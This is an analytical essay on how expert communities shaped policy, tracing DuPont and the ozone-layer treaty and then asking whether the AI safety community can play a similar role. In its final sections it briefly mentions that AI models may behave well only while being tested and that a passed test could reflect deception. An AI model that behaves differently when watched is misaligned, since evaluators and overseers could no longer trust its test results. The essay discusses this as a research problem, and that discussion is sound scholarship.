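The industry began investigating its product before anyone accused it of causing harm. In 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, calling it prudent to find out what the gases might do to plants and animals. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that paid for research at universities and government laboratories. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) puts the panel's eventual spending at $20 million or more. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives $3–5 million, perhaps because it counts only the early years. The date of the invitation suggests that DuPont did not set up the programme just to fend off regulation, but the company soon used it for that purpose, asking Congress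 and the agencies to wait two or three years for the results.

The money paid for real science. Andersen and colleagues credit it with speeding up the later investigation of the Antarctic ozone hole, because companies could release funds faster than governments. But the companies also wrote their own summaries of the evidence. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) reported that total ozone had increased slightly during the 1970s. Total ozone was a weak test of the theory. The method could not detect a trend smaller than 1 or 2 per cent a decade, and Molina and Rowland's chemistry predicted losses in the upper stratosphere, which holds only a small part of the ozone. Scientists reported losses there in the late 1980s. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, instruments as good as today's satellites could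 have detected the losses by the late 1950s.

Meanwhile the industry attacked the theory and the people who proposed it. Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the findings, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. Andersen and colleagues add that companies worked privately to discourage government funding of ozone research and to blacklist academics who spoke about policy. Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Merchants of Doubt*, describe continuing efforts to show that ozone depletion was not real, was trivial, or was caused by volcanoes. DuPont warned of the economic costs, saying that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

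In June 1975 DuPont advertised in the *New York Times* that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Greenpeace, which campaigned against the company, reports that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "utter nonsense". Maxwell and Briscoe portray the chairman, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who thought industry should work with government instead of resisting every environmental law. If he did call the theory nonsense, he was less open-minded than they suggest.

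Consumers acted before the scientific evidence was settled. At a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of CFC aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer-goods companies followed. According to a later account by the Clinton White House, the National Academy of Sciences upheld the two chemists' conclusions in 1976, and the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols two years later. Most of Europe did not ban them. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost a fifth of the global market because of the ban. It also left them with spare factories, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The scientists' first success therefore contributed to the poor profits that some writers say led DuPont to change its position later.

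### A "mature" market

In 1980, after an Academy report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed to regulate their other uses and in time to ban them. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented the manufacturers and their customers. Every congressional district had small refrigeration businesses, and their owners were more effective lobbyists than a few chemical companies. In any case, Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, and the official he chose to run the EPA regarded ozone depletion as a scare story.

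DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s. It all but halted the work shortly after Reagan's election, according to the journalist Eugene Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*. Linden says the company had spent $15 million, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million. DuPont said nobody would buy an expensive substitute while cheap CFCs were on sale. That was probably true, but the decision also meant the company would not have a replacement ready if the evidence went against CFCs.

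Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, new Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4 per cent, although *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* gives 5–7 per cent for the 1982 report. Such estimates depended on how much CFC production would grow. DuPont later acknowledged that emissions at three to five times the 1986 level would deplete ozone significantly. Emissions would triple in 37 years if they grew by 3 per cent a year, but in only 16 years at 7 per cent.

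DuPont and the Alliance told scientists that the market was "mature" and so would grow little. Robert Watson, who ran ozone research at NASA, believed them, and Linden reports that the claim made some scientists feel less urgency about new rules. In 1984 the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a talk that the market was expanding. DuPont's Donald Strobach told him that his figures were scandalously wrong, though they came from the EPA and the RAND Corporation. Production was rising by about 7 per cent a year. In March 1986 EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies that all predicted growth.

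DuPont officials insisted that their figures had looked flat until then, and a recession in 1982 had reduced sales. Watson rejected this explanation, telling Linden, "we now know that they were stating lies." His experience shows how closeness to a company can weaken an expert's judgement even when the company doesn't pay the expert. He had trusted the manufacturers on a commercial question that they seemed best placed to answer, without anyone needing to influence his scientific work on chemistry.

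### DuPont changes its position twice

In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this. Researchers later found that most stratospheric chlorine is held in stable compounds that don't harm ozone, but in the extreme cold of the polar winter those compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that spring sunlight splits into atoms that destroy ozone. They didn't have strong evidence of this until 1987, and in the meantime some of them favoured natural causes. The survey's Joseph Farman blamed CFCs immediately and confidently, which Andersen and colleagues say went beyond the evidence, though he was right. The "ozone hole" revived public interest in ozone depletion.

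In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence. Joe Steed was the environmental manager of the division that sold CFCs. Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist who had studied ozone for the US government before he joined the company in 1983 (McFarland 2007, *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*). They applied the models and assumptions of a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report to the new evidence that production was rising. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland concluded that the world should limit production to its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also wanted to act because he and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry moved first.

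DuPont waited to announce its change of policy until the Alliance had announced its own in September 1986. For a decade, DuPont had used uncertainty as a reason to wait. In a circular dated 26 September, it still saw no immediate hazard and expected the uncertainties to last for years or even decades, but it now thought it "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide in the meantime. It added that substitutes could be available in about five years if regulators or the market provided an incentive.

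American regulation did look likely. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) asked whether enough countries would sign a treaty "within the timeframe we expect for EPA regulation". The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within ten years. DuPont preferred 20 or 30 years and a treaty that would also bind its European rivals. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The EPA's earlier calculations implied that this cut would slow the build-up of chlorine but not stop it.

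Within weeks, scientists reported that aircraft flying into the ozone hole had detected chlorine monoxide, which Molina and Rowland's cycle produces. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. In his letter, as quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*, he reaffirmed the 1975 promise but denied that the evidence pointed to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

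On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a large scientific review led by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. It is unclear whether Heckert knew of the findings in advance. Steed and McFarland immediately recommended that DuPont end nearly all CFC production, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase CFCs out completely. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the phase-out was to proceed as substitutes became available.

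### Did scientists or profits move DuPont?

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on UN and State Department files. In his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, after which other governments and companies had to adapt.

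Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest mattered more. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell at five to ten times the price, and only a few large companies would be able to make them. Regulation would create a market for the substitutes, because nobody would pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs.

Substitutes could bring in more revenue than CFCs, which cost $1.30–$1.75 per kilogram in 1987. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the old price, sales of that size would bring in twice the revenue of the whole CFC business. Most customers would barely notice the increase. Even a tenfold rise in the price of refrigerant would add less than $3.20 to the cost of a refrigerator that holds 200 grams of it.

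The two accounts differ on when DuPont should have changed course. If Haas is right, it should have done so soon after the evidence changed or a trusted scientist explained it to the managers. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, it should have done so when regulation became more or less likely, or when expected profits changed.

| DuPont's decision | Evidence at the time | Regulation and profits at the time | Better fit |
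|---|---|---|---|
| All but ends work on substitutes, soon after November 1980 | Latest Academy estimate was a 16 per cent loss | Reagan's election made new rules unlikely | Maxwell and Briscoe |
| Supports international limits, September 1986 | Production growing; models showed that growth would deplete ozone | EPA wanted deep cuts; CFC profits had been weak for years | Both |
| Refuses to stop, 4 March 1988 | Chlorine linked to the ozone hole months earlier | Treaty required only a 50 per cent cut | Maxwell and Briscoe |
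| Agrees to stop, 24 March 1988 | Northern losses reported on 15 March | Prices and costs unchanged; stricter rules more likely | Haas |

The 1980 decision counts against Haas only if Linden has the date right. If the cutback continued into 1982, the Academy's lower estimates could have contributed to it.

Weak profits alone can't explain the timing of the 1986 decision, because profits had been weak since the late 1970s and DuPont had resisted controls for most of that period. The threat of regulation explains the timing better, but so does the review by Steed and McFarland, which reached managers in the same months. The two influences are also hard to separate, because growth in production alarmed both the EPA and DuPont's own scientists.

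The twenty days in March 1988 are the strongest evidence for Haas, because neither the cost of making substitutes nor the price of CFCs changed in that time. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had made its choice in 1986, when it moved towards substitutes, and that the panel's report only sped up the phase-out. A manager at the British producer ICI said much the same at the time. They are probably right about the direction DuPont was taking, but Heckert's letter shows that the chairman was still unwilling to commit himself on 4 March. He had also just repeated the 1975 promise to three senators, so ignoring the panel would have been embarrassing. The promise, which had done little for 13 years, may therefore have had some effect in 1988.

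DuPont officials went further and denied that money had played any part. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects all week. That is hard to believe of a company giving up a major product, although the managers may have seen no need to discuss effects they had already worked out in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe say that officials also expected the report to bring faster regulation. If this expectation influenced the decision, the scientists still caused the change, but they did so by making DuPont's managers worry about Congress and the EPA as well as about ozone.

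Falkner raises a better objection, which is that the report did not dictate any policy. Most industries that used CFCs had access to the same findings and still defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise. DuPont could have done the same, but it had revived its research programme in 1986 and stood to gain from moving early.

A comparison with Europe also supports the threat of regulation as the explanation. ICI and the French company Atochem knew the same science and, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes, but they resisted strict controls throughout the negotiations. Their governments had refused to ban CFC aerosols, so the companies had kept their largest market and faced little pressure at home. Although CFCs made up just 0.5 per cent of its sales, the German producer Hoechst did not accept an eventual phase-out until December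 1988, nine months after the panel's report, when a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut.

But the threat of regulation is partly evidence for Haas, since he claimed that the scientists moved the American government as well. Environmental groups and the frightening idea of a hole in the sky also helped to move it. Haas also defined the community in a way that made his claim easier to prove. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members he identified, includes Rowland, Molina, Cicerone and Watson, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state. If the people who made the State Department's policy belonged to the community, then its influence on the department is partly true by definition. It would be harder, and more interesting, to show that the scientists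 influenced Benedick.

DuPont probably moved when it did because of the scientists, though commercial prospects determined how hard it resisted. If CFCs had been very profitable in 1988 and no substitute had been in sight, the panel's report might well have led to another campaign like the one in 1975. Without the scientists, nobody would have had a reason to regulate a cheap, safe and useful gas.

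The profits were not assured either. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that the main substitutes were at least five years away and that one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Congress later imposed a windfall tax on the remaining CFC sales and limited some of the substitutes, and many customers found ways to do without DuPont's chemicals. These setbacks show that the company took a risk, but it may still have been motivated by money.

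### Industry experts on the treaty's panels

The Montreal Protocol allowed governments to tighten its limits as knowledge improved. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up four panels to advise governments on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Engineers from companies and armed forces sat on the technology panel and its specialist committees. This might seem to give CFC users too much influence over the treaty, since people whose employers used CFCs would be telling governments how fast anyone could stop using the chemicals.

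Negotiators had little choice, because companies held most of the relevant knowledge. A diplomat can't tell whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find out. He calls the companies' advantage "technological power". It let them exaggerate the difficulties, as the electronics industry did at first when it described CFC-113 as essential.

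Tolba tried to reduce this danger by favouring experts from organisations that had already promised to stop using the chemicals. These organisations had committed themselves to finding alternatives and would gain if their competitors had to do the same. The electronics company AT&T, for example, announced in January 1988 that it could clean circuits with a water-based process. It then joined others in sharing such methods, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The users' expertise worked against the interest of the producer DuPont, which had hoped to sell them a new solvent.

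The committee on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had a similar success. One of its chairmen, Thomas Morehouse, was in charge of ending the US Air Force's use of halons, and another, Gary Taylor, led the American committee that set fire-safety standards for them. Ninety per cent of halon emissions came from equipment tests and training, and the two men organised the research and demonstrations needed to end both uses. Governments then agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years earlier than for any other ozone-depleting chemical. An outside scientist could have recommended the same steps, but would not have had the authority to change the fire codes.

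These accounts come mostly from Andersen and colleagues, who were insiders. Stephen Andersen worked on the panels for years, and a co-author ran the treaty's secretariat. As insiders naturally would, they praise the panels' independence, but they are also frank about at least one private bargain. American law required labels on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, but electronics companies complained that they couldn't trace every component. The EPA agreed to "quietly not implement" the rule for them, and in return they stopped buying parts from suppliers that still used the chemicals. The bargain probably helped the ozone layer more than the labels would have. However, Congress had given consumers a right to this information, and officials and companies traded it away without asking consumers.

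The advice was least reliable where users depended on the producers. Refrigerator manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. The first was HCFC-22, which still contains chlorine but mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, it does 95 per cent less damage than the CFC it replaced in food packaging. The next was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine but is a powerful greenhouse gas. Governments later restricted both kinds of substitute. Falkner writes that officials in North America and Europe had been so keen to get substitutes quickly that they largely ignored warnings that this might be needed.

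Hydrocarbons were another option for household refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace, an outside campaign group, persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to try them, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers were content with HFC-134a.

The industry experts were more useful than harmful, because the treaty grew stricter after they joined. In July 1989 UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) set out options for amending the treaty, including a complete phase-out of CFCs, and governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end production by 2000. DuPont, Hoechst, the European Community and President Bush had already accepted a phase-out, so the experts probably had more effect on the details and the pace than on the goal. By 2017 the treaty had ended 99 per cent of production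 of the chemicals it controlled. Only about 15 per cent of their former uses had gone to HFCs, which is evidence against the idea that the chemical companies had captured the panels. The companies did, however, get a long head start for their own products in refrigeration, the market they cared about most.

### The refrigeration engineers

Engineers who design cooling equipment also knew a great deal about CFCs, and their professional body opposed controls for more than a decade. *Dynamics of Doubt* (Saha, 2025) studies the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) from 1974 to 1989. Its members were well placed to develop safer alternatives, but they treated concern about CFCs as an attack on engineering and on American technological leadership, and continued to do so after DuPont had accepted controls.

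Money only partly explains the refrigeration engineers' denial. They had careers and equipment to protect, but DuPont had far more at stake and gave way first. *Consumers of Doubt* (Saha, 2017) attributes their denial to optimism about technology combined with constant talk of scientific "uncertainty". The title refers to the engineers, who took up arguments that others had produced. They had good reason to be proud of CFCs, which had replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and it must have been galling to hear from atmospheric chemists that CFCs were dangerous.

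The engineers differed from the ozone scientists more in their field of expertise than in general scientific ability. Knowing how a compressor works gives no special insight into reactions in the stratosphere, but it lends authority to a claim that no safe replacement exists. DuPont had an advantage because it employed McFarland, who had measured ozone professionally and whose managers had reason to trust his judgement on the subject. ASHRAE's members apparently had nobody in that position. They shared values and a policy aim, much as an epistemic community does, but they did not revise their beliefs when the evidence contradicted them.

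The Montreal Protocol finally prompted the engineers to act. In June 1988, nine months after governments signed the treaty, ASHRAE planned new research, including work on recycling used refrigerant, because its industry needed data for the coming restrictions, according to *ASHRAE. [Meetings on chlorofluorocarbons]*. In 2017, the UN gave ASHRAE an award for its contribution to the treaty, according to ACHR News' *ASHRAE Earns Prestigious UN Environment Award for Dedication in Advancing Montreal Protocol* (2017).

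## 1992 to 2026: The theory of expert influence is tested and applied to AI safety

Haas's account of the ozone treaty was one of seven case studies in the 1992 special issue that set out his theory of epistemic communities. The others covered nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid, trade in services, banking regulation and the economic settlement after the Second World War. Political scientists have argued ever since about how much such cases prove. By 2019 researchers had begun to ask whether AI experts could repeat what the arms controllers had done. The answer depends partly on whether the AI safety community is an epistemic community. The main reason to doubt that it is one is that its members have few agreed ways of settling disputes.

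### What the 1992 studies found

The contributors used the method Haas recommended, which included comparing policy over time or between countries. Haas counted five of the seven groups as epistemic communities and thought the other two, the bank regulators and the postwar economists, only resembled them. He concluded that experts influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow the experts' wishes.

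In the issue's closing article, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Adler and Haas (1992) credited the communities with inventing policies, spreading them between countries and helping governments select them. They too thought lasting cooperation might depend on whether states used their power on the experts' behalf.

Most of the evidence for this limit comes from Ikenberry's *A World Economy Restored* (1992). During the Second World War, British and American officials tried to agree on rules for the world economy. The US State Department wanted free trade, but the British cabinet worried about unemployment and was considering keeping the empire's system of trade preferences, so the trade talks deadlocked. Treasury officials then moved the negotiations to currencies and credit, where economists who shared many of John Maynard Keynes's ideas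 found it easier to agree.

The British and Americans still had to settle who would finance trade deficits. Keynes proposed an international clearing union that could create $25–30 billion of a new currency, so that countries in deficit could go on trading without cutting spending at home. Countries in surplus would have had to accept this currency up to the full amount. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a smaller fund, in which a creditor risked only what it had paid in. In September 1943 the British gave up the idea of unlimited liability for creditors, and the remaining issues were fairly easy to settle. The agreement that governments signed at Bretton Woods in 1944 was closer to White's plan, as one would expect when the United States was the main creditor. But it also left governments free to pursue full employment, which the State Department's free-trade programme had not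 been designed to do.

Ikenberry thought these economists were at best a "primitive" epistemic community. Policymakers such as Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, had recruited them, and they became a community only while negotiating. They shared a professional outlook but no body of causal scientific claims. Politicians followed them mainly because free traders and economic planners could both support their plan. Ikenberry also said that two findings would undermine his argument: that leaders already had well-developed plans and hired experts to refine them, or that leaders would have reached roughly the same settlement anyway. Claims that AI researchers changed a company's decision should have to pass the same two tests.

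The economists succeeded largely because their plan was so useful to politicians, so Haas goes a little too far in reading the case as showing that experts could agree only on matters outside political dispute. More accurately, the economists prevailed once officials had moved the talks to a subject on which few powerful people had fixed positions. The biologists at Asilomar had a similar advantage in 1975, but the arms controllers did not have it on missile defence.

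### Easy cases and hand-picked experts

A researcher who starts with a successful treaty and looks for experts behind it will usually find some. Dunlop describes Haas's cases as extreme examples, which show the most that experts can achieve. By 2011 she had found 638 publications that cited his introduction, but few that tested the theory. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later studies looked at one group of scientists in one case. Even Anthony Zito, a sceptic, chose an easy test for the theory, the European Union's policy on acid rain. He expected the EU to suit experts because it offers many points of access and values new ideas, but found that it also gives opponents many chances to block a proposal. He concluded that experts are most likely to have influence early, before anyone knows what a change will cost.

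Dunlop's remedy is to judge experts by what decision-makers learn from them, since experts usually affect policy indirectly. This would reveal more failures and partial successes. It also sets a much lower standard, because an executive can learn all about a danger and then carry on as before.

A more serious problem is that decision-makers can choose their experts. Some communities form among researchers and wait for a government to ask their advice. Officials assemble others, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. Dunlop's examples include the Delors Committee, which worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that leaders already wanted. In the dispute over growth hormones for livestock, the EU and the United States each used its own community of experts to defend its policy, and the two communities interpreted the same evidence differently. In South Africa, a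 "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different account of AIDS and proposed radically different policies. If a government can choose between rival groups, the agreement within each group explains very little about the government's decision.

Cross replies that it makes no difference who brought the experts together, because a committee that officials appoint can develop views of its own. She adds that experts inside government have better access to decision-makers than outsiders do. Both points are fair, but they show only that such a group can be an epistemic community, not that it changed anything. Dunlop's work on hormones suggests a better reply, which is that officials who choose advisers for convenience can still learn from them. European Commission officials at first used their experts in a calculating way, but later seem to have absorbed some of the experts' outlook.

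Critics also doubt that expertise drives the experts. Ronald Krebs suggests that they may be serving their careers or reflecting their countries' interests. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe that gives this some support, since their policy preferences varied with their country and political leaning. Krebs also argues that leaders ask experts about technical consequences and rarely about basic political questions. Velikhov is a partial counterexample, because he advised Gorbachev on whether to build a Soviet Star Wars, though Gorbachev was already inclined against it.

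### Does cohesion make experts persuasive?

Cross hypothesizes that the more cohesive a community is, the more influence it will have. She proposes measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, and how far they share professional norms and a common culture. One of her examples is the senior military officers who represent EU governments in Brussels. When a government gives its officer a rigid position that breaks with the group's consensus, he will often send a deputy to read it out instead of attending himself.

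The best quantitative evidence comes from *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025), which covers 230,737 scientific papers, across 23 fields, that intergovernmental organisations cited in policy documents from 2015 to 2023. In fields where the leading authors formed larger co-authorship networks, citations tended to be concentrated among a smaller proportion of scientists. In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62 per cent of the scientists cited, produced 30 per cent of the cited work. In data science and AI, 3.5 per cent of the scientists cited produced the same share, and the 300 leading authors had no clear collaborative core.

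Asatani and colleagues then paired papers by the leading climate modellers with papers by other scientists on nearly identical subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the leading group's papers and 28.1 per cent of the others. The authors' standing therefore seems to matter as well as their subject, though a citation doesn't show that a paper changed policy. Some of the difference may also be circular. Of the 258 leading climate modellers, 97 had helped to write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which are among the documents counted, so some authors were probably citing themselves and their friends.

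A united group can be wrong, as refrigeration engineers were about CFCs for a long time. If such a group is persuasive whether or not its beliefs are true, a government or company that takes its advice has to rely on the group's own methods for catching mistakes.

### AI researchers as activists and employees

AI researchers began to organise around the dangers of their field in the mid-2010s. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. In January 2017 a meeting at Asilomar produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Several thousand AI researchers signed them, and over a dozen other sets of principles followed.

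The later meeting compares poorly with the one in 1975. The biologists had written rules specifying when a laboratory should use an airlock, and the agency that paid for most of their research adopted them the next day. The AI principles included a general call for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers, which hardly anyone would object to and no funder was ready to enforce. The signatures are decent evidence that many AI researchers shared some values, but not that anyone changed a decision.

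Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) made a stronger case for the researchers' influence, using Haas's theory and Cross's summary of the conditions that favour experts. Belfield worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, so he was assessing his own community. In his view, it had succeeded partly because AI was a new and confusing issue, and because its members could reach political and corporate leaders, became involved before the terms of the debate were settled, and seemed more united than their opponents. His other explanation was that companies could not easily replace the AI researchers they employed.

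The evidence for the second explanation is better. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, an AI project for the US Defense Department. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. The same spring, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. These people had leverage because their skills were scarce. Even AI specialists with little or no experience in industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

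Google's managers only had to fear losing their staff, not believe that the staff understood military AI better than they did, so Haas's theory isn't needed to explain this. Bargaining power based on scarce skills works as well for a mistaken cause as for a sound one, and it lasts only as long as the skills are scarce. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Belfield expected the number to grow, but the effect on bargaining power was uncertain because demand might grow too. AI systems that can do a researcher's work would weaken researchers' bargaining power, much as many new graduates would. Non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions were already weakening it.

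Belfield's "AI community" was also much wider than the AI safety community. It included engineers, students and campaigners on many subjects, such as bias and immigration enforcement. A successful protest against a military contract is only indirect evidence that people who worry about losing control of AI could stop a company from releasing a model.

In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, Matthijs Maas was among those who doubted that AI experts were coherent enough to play the part Adler gives to the arms controllers. Belfield conceded that AI experts had neither won a ban on autonomous weapons nor stopped military research, but he credited them with helping to put the subject on the international agenda. The best-known evidence for this is an open letter signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they signed it from July 2015 onwards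 and governments had already agreed in late 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. However, members of the campaign against these weapons had been lobbying before that agreement, and some talked privately with the diplomats.

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the narrower safety community. Navaie (2026) summarises their findings in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. They describe an epistemic community rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions connect its members, who rely heavily on trust and reputation. The group has a large influence on policy for its size and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture.

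The AI safety community is probably a cohesive group inside a field that isn't cohesive. Asatani and colleagues found that AI has no collaborative core, but they counted published papers across all of data science and AI, whereas much of the safety community's discussion happens on forums. Cohesion helps the community's members act together, but the lack of it in the wider field means that an official who dislikes their advice can easily find equally qualified AI researchers who disagree with them.

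### Values, causal beliefs and policy aim

Of the four features in Haas's definition, the AI safety community most clearly has shared values. Its members want to prevent catastrophes even when a system's average performance is excellent, and many think the risk of severe, irreversible harm justifies precautions before the evidence is complete. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". AI researchers disagree about how much attention present harms deserve compared with later ones, but those who put present harms first would often not count themselves part of this community.

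People in the AI safety community share causal beliefs only at a general level. Navaie cites an essay by Alex Flint that reduces the case for concern to a few premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, and companies that chase profit without coordinating make the danger worse. Most people in AI safety would probably accept these. But the premises don't specify which ways of training a model are dangerous, or which safeguard would help most.

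Haas suggested identifying the members of a community by checking whether their models share the same main variables and equations. The ozone scientists could have passed this test, and their equations let them estimate what a cut in production would achieve. AI safety researchers have hypotheses, for example that a model may learn to behave well only while someone is testing it, and experiments that bear on some of them. But they have no comparable way to calculate how much a given safeguard lowers the risk.

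Researchers do share a policy aim, if it is described broadly enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers from around the world agree should be studied. It also calls for governments to make frontier developers disclose more. It suggests that a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to managing the risks, because researchers had for years predicted some of the previous year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not been enough to prevent them.

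If they are right, Haas's theory fits AI less well than it fitted ozone, because the obstacle is cost more than ignorance. A company that understands the problem but finds the remedy too expensive needs a law, a customer or a competitor to change the cost, and better advice will not do that.

The agreement also weakens as proposals become more specific. For example, lawmakers could decide which models a safety law covers by the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds at least three camps among researchers. Some think such thresholds work if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor guide to danger, and others would use them only alongside better measures.

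### How would anyone settle an argument about AI safety?

The AI safety community is weakest in its tests of validity, partly because most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often have to show that it will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

Showing that an AI model rarely fails takes a lot of testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in every 1,000 such cases. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Both conclusions hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves no differently while being tested. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but they have long records of how aircraft fail. Navaie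 thinks no such number makes sense for AI yet, because researchers lack comparable records and can't list the ways a model might go wrong.

Models can behave differently when they are being tested, and Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. The worry is reasonable, but it can make the belief that a model is dangerous impossible to refute, because both passing and failing a test could count as evidence for it. Ozone scientists risked being proved wrong in 1987, when they sent aircraft into the ozone hole to look for chlorine monoxide and might not have found it. AI safety researchers can take a similar risk by announcing before an experiment which results would make them less worried.

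Navaie also tried to measure the field's habits. He checked ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Is sufficiently open about data and methods | 1 |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports its results completely | 1 |

The four papers that reported worst-case results all came from areas that study worst-case testing, including red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. None of the six papers on interpreting models or training them with human feedback reported worst-case results.

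Navaie considers the absence of independent checks the most important result. He calculates that the true share of alignment papers with such a check could still be as high as 27.8 per cent. At that rate, a random sample of ten papers would contain none about one time in 26. He coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is in progress.

The measure has a flaw that a larger sample won't fix. A new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so many sound papers in other sciences would also score zero. The pilot does suggest that alignment researchers don't usually get an outside check before they publish. To find out whether the checks ever happen, someone would have to follow each paper for several years, look for attempts to repeat it, and do the same for another branch of AI as a comparison.

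Lack of access is probably a bigger obstacle than habit. Chemists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere without DuPont's permission, but an outside team can't repeat an experiment on a model that a company keeps confidential.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Among other things, it would require researchers to register their plans in advance, publish failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Researchers could withhold dangerous details if they documented their reasons, and random audits would discourage box-ticking. The rules are sensible, but Navaie recognises that a laboratory that adopted them alone would take on burdens its rivals avoided.

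### Summaries of evidence and the search for consensus

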